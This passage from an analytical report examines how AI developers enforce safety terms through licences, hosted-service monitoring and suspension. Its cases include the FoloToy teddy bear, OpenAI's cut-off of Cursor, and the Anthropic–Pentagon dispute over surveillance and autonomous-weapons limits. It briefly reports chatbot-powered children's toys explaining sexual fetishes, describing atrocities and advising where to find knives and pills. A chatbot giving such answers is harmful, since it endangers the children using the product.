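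The conflict rate depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an AI-specific licence generally requires an application to carry its terms forward. The rate fell to 3.2% when they instead applied a European Commission compatibility table, which was not designed for such licences. They also calculated that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found, which suggests that many developers picked the wrong one.

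A later study from the same university, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. Where every licence was known, applications kept a model's AI-specific type of licence in 4.2% of cases. The code-writing model StarCoder has a responsible-AI licence, but of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 had dropped that type of licence. Permissive licences were kept through the whole chain 95.1% of the time. The 4.2% is ten times the earlier figure, but the two studies used different samples and counting rules, so the difference is not evidence of better compliance.

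| Study | Sample | AI-specific licences kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links between models and projects | 0.4% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | 87,639 chains with known licences, out of 232,270 | 4.2% |

These numbers measure labels, not misuse or legal status. Suppose a programmer writes an application that downloads StarCoder from its official page, and the programmer publishes the application's code under the MIT licence. That licence covers the programmer's code, and StarCoder's restrictions may still apply, but someone who reads only the application's licence will not learn about them. The July 2026 sample also covers only popular models whose developers disclosed their training data. Just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face disclose it, and it is unknown whether the rest do better or worse.

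People neglect even easy licence requirements. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked for the licence text and copyright notices that permissive licences require users to keep. Of 4,077 permissively labelled models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Even where a model's files were complete, only 5.75% of applications preserved its copyright notice. Keeping a notice takes almost no effort, so carelessness probably explains much of the loss.

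Jewitt and colleagues, who treat models much like ordinary software, warn that a user who ignores these requirements may be infringing copyright. Henderson and Lemley would dispute the comparison with software. If the weights have no copyright, a missing notice does not expose the user to an infringement claim over them. By the same reasoning, the developer loses its main legal claim against a user who ignores a safety restriction.

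Licence labels matter less when a model stays on the provider's servers. In a preliminary finding, Jewitt and colleagues report that 81.5% of projects using commercial AI services had permissive licences. Anyone who copies such a project still needs access to the service, and usually must accept the provider's terms to get it. But someone who copies a project built on downloaded weights may never see the developer's terms.

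### Compliance without a court case

A company may obey a licence that a court would not enforce. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that usage terms may have more effect on corporate users, who want to avoid long and expensive litigation. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, which found that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law would not make them. B has particular reason to be careful because its clinics may ask whether it has the right to use the model, and its lawyers will not want to answer that the licence is probably void.

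The cost of a lawsuit can be enough to decide a dispute. Jewitt and colleagues give the example of ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company that shut down because of the cost of defending a copyright suit, long before any final judgment. That suit was about training data, not use restrictions, but a small integrator facing a large developer in court would have the same problem.

This is a plausible reply to Henderson and Lemley, but the licence studies cannot confirm or refute it because they examined public projects, many of which may be by hobbyists or researchers. Companies like B usually keep their code private. The people most likely to comply are also not the ones developers worry about most. Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictive terms can discourage honest safety researchers without stopping people who intend harm.

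No court appears to have enforced a behavioural restriction in an AI licence. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over one by the end of 2024, despite clear evidence of misuse. Meta sent takedown requests to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. When people used open-weight image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a model developer, sued website operators under California's unfair competition law. In July 2026, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* still described responsible-AI licences as untested and without legal precedent.

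Developers have reasons to avoid being the first to sue over their own terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that a developer that sues could lose and make preemption law worse for every other provider. Many developers also trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have forbidden collecting it, so if a developer won, website owners could use the ruling against it.

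## Can the provider detect and stop a breach?

A provider may not need a lawsuit to enforce its safety terms, even if it would struggle to win one. If the model runs on A's servers, B's software has to send A a request for every answer, and A can refuse those requests. B would then have to go to court if it thought A had acted wrongly.

A still needs a legal right to stop supplying the model. If A cuts off a paying customer for breaking a non-binding term, it may itself breach the supply contract, unless that contract allows suspension or lets A end it without giving a reason, as Anthropic's does. Such a clause lets a provider put real pressure on a customer to follow a memorandum that no court would enforce.

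### How a hosted provider intervenes

Each request to a hosted model carries a key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's account. The provider's servers check the key and can run the request's text through a classifier, a program that scores it for forbidden content. Another classifier can check the model's answer before the servers send it.

This lets A refuse a single request, limit how many requests the account may send, withdraw a feature, or move B to a different version of the model. A can also cancel the key, which stops everything B has built on the model from working. Cancelling a key takes moments, but the decision takes longer because somebody has to work out what the account was doing and whether it broke a rule.

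Most leading providers monitor requests and reserve the right to ban customers, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. But a classifier can use only the text it receives, which may not show who is asking. A question about where families keep their kitchen knives is harmless from a cook but worrying from a four-year-old. The provider may not even know that the product is a toy, though the integrator does.

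### What the provider can see and change on each route

When B uses A's API directly, A can see every request and answer, and can act on them immediately. Privacy terms can remove much of this ability. If A agrees not to retain B's data, a classifier can still block a request as it passes through, but A will have no text with which to investigate a complaint, notice a pattern that builds up over weeks, or show an arbitrator what B's software sent. A and B could compromise by letting A keep only the requests that a classifier has flagged, though a company handling patients' records may refuse even that.

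The developer sees even less when customers use its model through a cloud company. Under the older Bedrock terms, for example, Amazon did not pass customers' content on to Anthropic. The developer then depends on the cloud company to notice a problem, and probably also to cut off an individual customer. How fast the cloud company acts depends on its contract with the developer. The developer can also withdraw the model from the cloud service, but that would affect every customer who uses it there.

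When a model runs on a customer's closed network, the provider may see nothing of how it is used. The provider can install filters with the model, but the customer runs the machines. The provider can still withhold updates and support, or issue a software licence that expires unless both sides renew it, but these measures work slowly. Privacy terms matter less here because the provider already sees little or nothing. OpenAI kept its Pentagon deployment in the cloud, where it could run its own safeguards.

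With an open-weight model, the developer has no key to cancel. It can change the next release, but copies already downloaded keep working, and it can otherwise act only through the licence. But many integrators rent such a model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, and the hosting company can monitor and suspend them much as A can with B. The developer would need the hosting company's help to enforce its safety terms this way.

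### The view beyond the direct customer

Even on the most open route, A sees B's account but not the clinics behind it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that no company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture. The developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The company that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that uses the product understands the work best, but may never hear about failures found further up the chain. Reed and colleagues attribute some of this to commercial confidentiality. Other risks arise only when separate companies' components interact, so nobody knows about them until the product is in use.

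Outsiders cannot easily find out who uses a model either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links between about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents, which leave out private deals. A would have to ask B which clinics use the software, and B may regard its customer list as a trade secret.

Providers often don't ask developers what they plan to build. In March 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported on a test in which its researchers signed up as developers with five providers. According to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built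 a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. NBC News identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not stop the testers from building the bear on its platform. Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer adds suitable safeguards, but it never showed its extra guidelines for such products to developers who signed up as individuals.

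Google forbids developers to use its models in products aimed at under-18s. The researchers still found five toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Google's models, and more than 20 whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's. Some of the claims are doubtful, since a few sellers misspelled the names of the products they claimed to use.

### FoloToy

The best-documented suspension of an integrator had begun with a report from the same consumer group. *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), published that November by U.S. PIRG Education Fund, tested four toys containing chatbots. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In conversations lasting up to an hour, Kumma explained sexual fetishes and asked the user which would be the most fun to explore. When set to use a model from the French developer Mistral, it gave advice on where to find knives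 and pills and how to light matches.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, without disclosing the terms, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI told OPB, for *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), and other reporters that FoloToy had violated its policies. Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit. Stopping all sales mattered because OpenAI's suspension could not have affected the Mistral version. A suspended integrator can also find another supplier. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

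It is unclear how long the suspension lasted. FoloToy resumed sales in late November, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review", and its website offered two GPT-5.1 models. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, took this as a sign that OpenAI had relented, but neither company confirmed it. The following March, OpenAI told the consumer group that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it no longer had, or it may have regained access without OpenAI realising. Either possibility is a problem for a provider that relies on suspension, because the public, and possibly OpenAI itself, could not tell whether the suspension was working.

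When the group retested the Kumma bear in December 2025, it no longer explained kinks or how to light a match. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in the group's November 2026 tests of seven toys, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. A talking bunny from another company, Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, even though the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first.

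Both companies had bad publicity in 2025, but only FoloToy is known to have lost its model supplier, so its better results are slight evidence that suspension helped. But FoloToy also stopped its own sales, changed models and said it had strengthened its filters, and any of these could explain the results.

Suspending one toymaker did little to make other AI toys safer. In January 2026, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) found that in its own tests, 27% of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children, although every toy had some safeguards. In November, NBC journalists bought the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat for children aged three and up. When they asked it about historical atrocities, it described massacres and gang rape. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). By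 3 December, Amazon had removed toys from several brands and was requiring makers of AI toys to get its approval before selling them (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

The shops acted before any provider was reported to have done so, but they could only stop new sales. Antipov (2026) points out in the Russian-language article *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* that taking a toy off sale does not recall the ones already in people's homes. A provider that hosts the model could disable those toys too, if it knew which account they used. Contixo advertised the cat as running on ChatGPT, but nobody could establish which model it used.

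### Two cut-offs in 2026

A provider may also act before it has proved any breach. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, gives the planned end date as 12 November, which left Cursor 76 days to prepare. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that, based on past experience, it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to distance itself from Cursor, because SpaceX develops AI models too. An integrator in this position has little chance of disproving the stated reason, because it concerns what the provider expects rather than what the integrator has done.

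Customers can also lose a model when they have done nothing wrong. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a model it had released only days earlier. Sekulich (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns* that Anthropic responded by disabling both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which of its customers' users were foreign nationals. Although it was following a government order rather than enforcing a contract, the case shows that a hosted provider can cut off access quickly, but may cut off more users than it needs to.

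### Which of the four A–B terms could A check?

Even if B uses A's API directly and A is allowed to keep the text of requests, A could check only parts of the four terms from its own servers.

| Term | What A can see | What A needs from B or the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist approves each order | The request for an order and the model's answer | Whether anyone approved the order before B's software sent it |
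| Patients do not use the model directly | Wording that suggests a patient is typing | Who had signed in, since every request arrives under B's key |
| B reports incidents | A dangerous answer | Whether a clinic acted on it, whether it hurt anyone, and when B found out |
| B tests before each update | Changes to A's own model, and the version B's software asks for | Changes to B's screens and filters, and the test results |

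The testing term is the easiest for A to enforce. A can keep B's account on the old version of the model until B sends its test results, as long as A still runs that version. But A can't stop B from changing B's own software without testing the change.

A has much less control over the pharmacist's approval, which happens after the answer has left A's servers. B could help by marking each request for an order and sending A a daily count of approvals, with no patient data. If A had handled 3,000 marked requests and B reported 2,400 approvals, A would ask about the other 600. Some would be orders that a doctor cancelled or started again, but a sudden jump in the gap could reveal that B had switched off the approval screen. But B could invent approvals, so A would still need its right to audit B's records.

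B could also attach a code to each request identifying the clinic it came from. Without these codes, A can't tell which clinic is breaking the rules by letting patients use the software, and may have to cut off every clinic to stop that one.

### The cost of cutting off access

Cutting off medication software is more serious than cutting off a toy because it affects patients, whose clinics have done nothing wrong. Even if B has kept a manual process ready, the clinics may have few staff who remember how to use it. B knows this too, and if it doubts that A would ever disconnect 200 clinics, the threat of suspension is much less likely to deter it. Suspension may therefore be least useful as a threat for the products people depend on most.

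A can reduce the problem by refusing only requests that create new orders, so that staff can still look up drug information, or by giving the clinics a few days' warning before it stops the service. Both options carry risk. If B has removed the approval screen, orders will continue unchecked during the warning period, and A would have to judge whether those orders are more dangerous than a sudden return to paper. A provider that knows little about clinics is badly placed to make that judgment alone, but it could at least agree in advance with B and the clinics which faults justify an immediate stop.

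### Reasons not to look

The fees A earns give it a reason to overlook a breach, and also a reason not to look for one. Legal liability can be another reason not to look. If an injured patient sued A for negligence, a log showing that A saw dangerous doses and did nothing would help the patient's case. Without a log, A could more easily claim that it didn't know. A promise not to retain data protects patients' privacy, but it can also suit a provider that doesn't want to find breaches.

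Weak vetting at sign-up is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Checking every new developer costs money, and most will never build anything for children or patients. Providers also have reputations to protect, and OpenAI reacted to the Kumma report within a day. But the toymaker was small and presumably brought in little revenue, and Cursor's new owner was a competitor. Neither case shows that a provider would suspend a large customer that isn't a competitor over safety.

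Consumer researchers and journalists, who earned nothing from the toys, found the faults in Kumma and the plush cat. A and B could arrange something similar by paying an independent tester to use the software as a clinic would and send its findings to A and the clinics at the same time. A would then find it harder to ignore a bad result, because the clinics could ask what it had done about it.

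## What did the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute show about contractual limits?

The most closely documented dispute over safety terms in an AI supply contract involved a government, not two companies. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by trying to shut Anthropic out of federal and defence work, and two federal courts have ruled on that response. The rulings put much of the negotiation on the public record, but they set no precedent on enforcing a usage policy, because Anthropic did not sue the Pentagon for breaking its limits.

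### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies one of these platforms as the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir runs on classified networks. The paper cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in Maven for the war with Iran.

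Anthropic's partners had agreed to a special usage policy for Pentagon work. It was looser than the commercial policy and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin called it "a purely contractual limit". Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything.

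The Pentagon raised no recorded objection to the limits at first. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the two sides began negotiating a further deployment in September 2025, on the Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon now wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. It argued that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with large amounts of data about Americans when they wrote surveillance law.

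On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In a strategy memo, he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks the second instruction covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

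Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but he still required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two different laws. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had written the risk assessment behind the designations. On 4 March he emailed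 Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, so Anthropic risked far more than the value of the contract by insisting on two clauses.

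### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal, negotiated over a few days, was "rushed". The wording OpenAI released starts from "any lawful use" and then refers to existing laws and policies on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in law enforcement. OpenAI said the contract refers to these rules "as they exist today".

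Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March Altman posted an amendment. It provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

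Public pressure led OpenAI to obtain a stronger surveillance term three days after announcing the deal. OpenAI has released only extracts of the contract, and Tillipman points out that it did not say what type of contract it had signed.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws behind the designations have different routes of appeal. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial activity with the company.

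Judge Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier that openly "insists on particular contracting terms". By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version before installing it.

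The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. Judges Katsas and Rao formed the majority, and Judge Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", a concern that would apply to any supplier's model.

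On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

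| Measure | Latest step | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Judge Lin ruled against it on 27 August | Agencies may not carry it out, but may end contracts with Anthropic by lawful means |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic | Judge Lin ruled against it on 27 August | Unlawful |
| Designation under the military procurement law | Judge Lin ruled against it on 27 August | Unlawful |
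| Exclusion under the 2018 Act | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September | In force, with the rehearing request undecided in mid-November |
| "Any lawful use" in Pentagon contracts | Hegseth's memo of 9 January | Pentagon policy, which Anthropic's lawsuits did not challenge |
| A similar clause for civilian agencies | The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed it | A draft as of March 2026 |

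The D.C. Circuit and California rulings can both stand because they interpret different statutes. Anthropic accepted throughout that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Judge Lin agreed that it was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The two sides still dispute whether the Pentagon can also keep a supplier's products out of other companies' defence work. For now it can, so a developer that insists on its limits may lose business with integrators as well as with the Pentagon. The trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

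### The contracts behind one model

At least three agreements affected what the Pentagon could do with Claude:

- Anthropic's prototype agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025.
- Anthropic's commercial terms with Palantir.
- Palantir's own contract with the Pentagon.

Because of privity, a limit in Anthropic's terms with Palantir does not bind the Pentagon unless Palantir repeated it in its government contract or the Pentagon accepted it some other way. Otherwise the Pentagon could use Claude for prohibited surveillance without breaching any contract of its own, and Anthropic would have a claim only against Palantir. A limit in the July 2025 agreement might not cover that use either, because it may apply only to work done under that agreement.

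An integrator can also make two incompatible promises. Hegseth's memo applies to any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, which on its face includes contracts with integrators. Suppose an integrator has promised the Pentagon "any lawful use" and promised the developer that nobody will use the model in autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon asks for a lawful autonomous weapon, the integrator has to break one of them.

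The court record suggests that Anthropic's limits were in a contract the Pentagon had not signed. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to the usage policy. In his risk assessment, Michael referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". He did not name the contractor, though Palantir is the most likely candidate. Anthropic's brief is less specific and describes the Pentagon as operating "subject to" the policy.

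Anthropic and Palantir have not published their terms, which leaves several questions open:

- Did Palantir have to put the two limits into its contract with the Pentagon?
- Did it promise that the Pentagon would comply, or only to make reasonable efforts?
- Did it have to tell Anthropic about a prohibited use?
- Who would decide whether a use was prohibited?
- Could Anthropic suspend or end the supply, and how quickly?

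An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Michael nevertheless listed the incident among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk. A developer with no right to information can only ask informally, and a customer may take the question as interference. If the contract had required the Pentagon to report regularly on how it used Claude, asking about the operation would have been routine.

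### The two kinds of limit compared

Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses outright. OpenAI accepted a general permission and defined its limits mainly by reference to existing law.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The Pentagon may use Claude except for two purposes | The Pentagon may use the model for any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws" |
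| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | What existing law and Pentagon policy allow |
| If the law changes | The limits stay the same | OpenAI says the contract refers to the law at the time of signing |
| Exceptions | According to Michael, the Pentagon would have to ask Anthropic | Intelligence agencies need a new agreement |
| Control during use | None once the model is installed | OpenAI runs the model and its safeguards in the cloud |

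OpenAI's surveillance term is in one respect the wider of the two. It does not require the surveillance to be "mass", so read literally it covers surveillance of a single American, though its other wording may remove most of that extra coverage.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is ambiguous. The sentence may prohibit domestic surveillance and state that the law does too, or it may prohibit only domestic surveillance that is already illegal, in which case it adds little. Tillipman prefers the second reading because the rest of the published wording also defers to existing law.

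The word "intentionally" can narrow OpenAI's term further. For example, analysts might have the model search millions of phone location records for one foreign agent and get back a list of 400 Americans who were near him. Under OpenAI's term, the analysts could say they meant to monitor only the foreigner. Under Anthropic's, their purpose matters less than whether processing so many Americans' records counts as mass surveillance. An auditor could count the records in a log, but the two sides would still need to agree on how many made the surveillance "mass". Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products like the list, or setting out a procedure for dealing with them.

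The reference to law "as it exists today" could help OpenAI if the Pentagon loosened its policy on autonomous weapons, since the older policy would still apply. It would help less if government lawyers reinterpreted the existing text. A limit based on existing law also cannot address Anthropic's original objection, that the law allows some kinds of AI surveillance because nobody had thought of them when Congress wrote it.

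### Who interprets the limit?

Tillipman thinks the two approaches differ mainly in who interprets the limits. In her account, Anthropic wanted to keep the power to enforce its own limits, while OpenAI left interpretation to the government. She is right about what each company sought, but the practical difference is smaller for a model on a closed network. Pentagon staff would have been the first to interpret Anthropic's limits too, because Anthropic could not see how they were using the model.

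The difference would matter more in a later dispute. A judge or arbitrator applying Anthropic's clause would ask what the parties meant by "mass surveillance", and the Pentagon's opinion on surveillance law would not settle the question. Under OpenAI's clause, the argument would be largely about that law. The Pentagon would act on its own reading of the law until a court rejected it, and by then the surveillance might have been going on for years.

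Both companies could have reduced this problem by naming an independent person with a security clearance to decide disputed cases. OpenAI's published wording names no such person, and according to Michael, Anthropic proposed to decide on exceptions itself.

### OpenAI's safeguards and its right to leave

OpenAI relies more on what it calls its "safety stack" than on the contract's wording. It says the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, that OpenAI controls access and monitoring, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI can also run and update classifiers to check that the Pentagon respects its limits. Tillipman considers the classifiers potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal, since they can block a request before any harm occurs.

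This arrangement gives OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had. Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" over military operations, although Anthropic could not stop an installed model from doing anything. The Pentagon then accepted a system that allows OpenAI to refuse requests, possibly because OpenAI gave way on the principle. Altman told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and said he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

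The published wording does not settle what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon could argue that "any lawful use" entitles it to an answer, and OpenAI could argue that the agreement lets it run its safeguards. Hegseth's memo favours the Pentagon's position. The safeguards therefore depend on OpenAI's right to keep running them unchanged.

OpenAI's right to end the agreement adds less. OpenAI would first have to find out what the Pentagon had done, and ending the agreement would stop only future use. A government that depends on a model may also refuse to give it up. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A threat to leave also has little force if the Pentagon has another supplier, and Altman expected at least one competitor,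 probably xAI, to tell it, "We'll do whatever you want."

A supplier's options in a dispute also depend on the type of contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier usually has to keep working and claim money later. Anthropic's July 2025 deal was an "other transaction" agreement, a more flexible type that falls outside the main procurement rules and gives the parties only the dispute and termination rights they negotiate. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government knows which type of contract OpenAI has.

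### Who should set the limits?

The government holds that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the military fights, within the law. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, likewise concludes from the September ruling that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

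Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting supports part of this argument. He said Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time for any exception to the limits. Anthropic denies that it ever sought an approval role, and Judge Lin found no evidence of one beyond this offer. But a commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier during an attack. The parties could have avoided that problem by agreeing on the exceptions in advance.

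Thayer's argument is less persuasive about how Claude became embedded. The Pentagon's partners accepted Anthropic's limits at the start, before the military had come to depend on the model, and the Pentagon later asked to remove them. If the Pentagon found the limits intolerable, it could decline to renew and move to another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move.

That is also the core of the case for letting suppliers set terms. A company can normally decide what to sell and on what conditions, and a buyer can refuse. Anthropic also had a technical reason for its limits. It had trained and tested Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits reflected the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, where the question was whether Claude worked reliably enough, but weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic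 was also judging gaps in American law.

Other critics sympathise with Anthropic's limits but do not think a contract should set them. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, accepts that Anthropic may legally set its own terms. He objects that nobody elected its leaders, that a new chief executive or board could drop the limits, and that private protections reduce the pressure on Congress to pass permanent ones. Tillipman adds that contracts bind only the parties who sign them, and that officials and companies can change them without public debate.

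Gantt's point about unelected executives has merit, but it does not show that Anthropic should have removed the limits. Congress can pass a law on military AI whether or not a supplier's contract contains limits. His claim about political pressure is also hard to test. The limits were in place from 2024 without prompting legislation, and they became a national issue only because the Pentagon tried to remove them. As he says, voters would have learned less about the government's plans if the Pentagon had quietly accepted the limits. Even so, a contractual limit is better than none while Congress does nothing, as long as nobody mistakes it for a law.

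### Which lessons apply to companies?

Several features of the dispute depended on the customer being a state. If company B dislikes company A's pharmacist term, it can refuse to sign and look for another model, but it cannot declare A a national security risk, threaten it with the Defense Production Act or forbid other companies to deal with it. A private customer also lacks the government's special powers to change a contract or end it for convenience, unless the contract grants them. A judge would probably also be more willing to grant A an injunction against medication software than against a military operation.

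A would also lose some protection. Anthropic won in California largely because the Constitution bars the government from punishing speech and from imposing certain penalties without a hearing, but those rules do not bind a private customer. If A criticised B's safety record in a newspaper and B cancelled its contract in response, A would have to rely on the contract or on some other law.

Contracts between companies would have much the same problems with privity and closed networks. A large customer can also play suppliers off against each other. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised the concerns it did, and a hospital chain could tell A the same.

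Government terms can also enter contracts between companies. The draft clause for civilian agencies would stop AI systems from refusing work because of the "Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". That wording appears to cover the company that provides a contractor's model. If the agency adopted the clause and B wanted to sell its software to federal hospitals, B might have to ask A to waive parts of its usage policy, even though A had never dealt with the government.

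Wording matters to A and B too. If they changed "Patients do not use the model directly" to "B will not intentionally let patients use the model", B could ignore signs that clinics were sharing passwords with patients and still say it had not intended patients to use the model. If they replaced the pharmacist term with permission for "any lawful use", B would need a pharmacist's approval only where the law required it, which might vary by state and type of order.

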